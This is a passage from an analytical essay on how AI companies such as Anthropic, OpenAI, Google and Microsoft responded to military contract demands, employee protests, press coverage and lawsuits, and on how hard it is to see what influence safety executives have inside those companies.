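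The Pentagon wanted similar terms from several companies, which allows a rough comparison. Fortune (2026) reports that Altman told staff OpenAI would seek the same limits as Anthropic. OpenAI then announced its own deal with the Pentagon at about the time Anthropic was losing its contracts, and Google agreed to the Pentagon's terms two months later. All three companies had senior people responsible for AI safety, so having such people can't explain why only Anthropic refused. Anthropic has the officer with the most formal authority, but that authority didn't cover this decision. A more likely explanation is that Anthropic's founders wanted both the officer and the limits.

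### Publicity, law and customers

The timing of most concessions fits publicity better than the work of any executive. Crampton was in her post throughout the months when Microsoft's staff protested, and the company changed course within 50 days of the Guardian's article. OpenAI changed course about a week after Vox's article. The presence of an executive both before and after the change can't explain its timing, but it might explain why the company changed course at all, since a company with nobody to take the complaint seriously might have waited for the story to fade.

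Publicity mostly led to minor concessions, such as a document, a waiver or the end of some subscriptions. The two largest concessions, Anthropic's settlement and OpenAI's retreat on nonprofit control, both involved people who could go to court. Pi and colleagues likewise found that enforcement largely determines whether an organisation keeps a promise to change. Two cases don't establish a pattern, but they suggest that campaigners seeking a major concession should look for a law they can use before seeking an ally inside the company.

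Customers can make a company more or less willing to grant outside demands. Microsoft had a commercial reason to act because it risked losing users' trust, and Smith told staff that protecting privacy had "business value". A government that buys AI for its armed forces can make a company less willing, since it can punish the company for setting limits. Google protected a government contract both when it refused demands over Nimbus and when it refused demands over classified work.

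Employees have bargaining power that other campaigners lack, because they are hard to replace. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) cites the researcher Haydn Belfield's argument that this power comes from the short supply of AI talent. That helps explain why Google's employees won the dispute over Project Maven in 2018, but not why they lost in 2026, when AI skills were hardly less valuable. By then, Google may have cared more about military contracts, or expected fewer people to leave because competitors were taking the same work.

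### Influence that outsiders would not see

Cases like these are a poor guide to an executive's influence. Suppose a safety executive warns that a planned contract will cause a scandal, and the company turns it down. The contract then draws no press coverage or employee petition, so researchers don't record the case. If the company ignores her, the dispute may become famous. A list of famous disputes therefore overrepresents executives' failures. Pi and colleagues acknowledge that public sources favour high-profile disputes and leave out organisations' internal measures.

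Even when a company acts on internal advice, it may give another reason. Google's official explanation for leaving the drone contest left out the ethics review, which became public only because Bloomberg saw records that mentioned it. A company may not want to offend a customer by calling its project unethical, or to encourage staff to object to the next project. Lawyers may also prefer a statement that cites contract terms and leaves out who argued for what.

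On the other hand, companies publicize their responsible AI staff when it benefits them. Microsoft's transparency report credits the Office of Responsible AI with identifying risks in Copilot Cowork before its release. The decision to cut off a military unit over mass surveillance was far more prominent, and many employees wanted it. If Crampton's office had led that decision, Smith would have had good reason to tell employees so.
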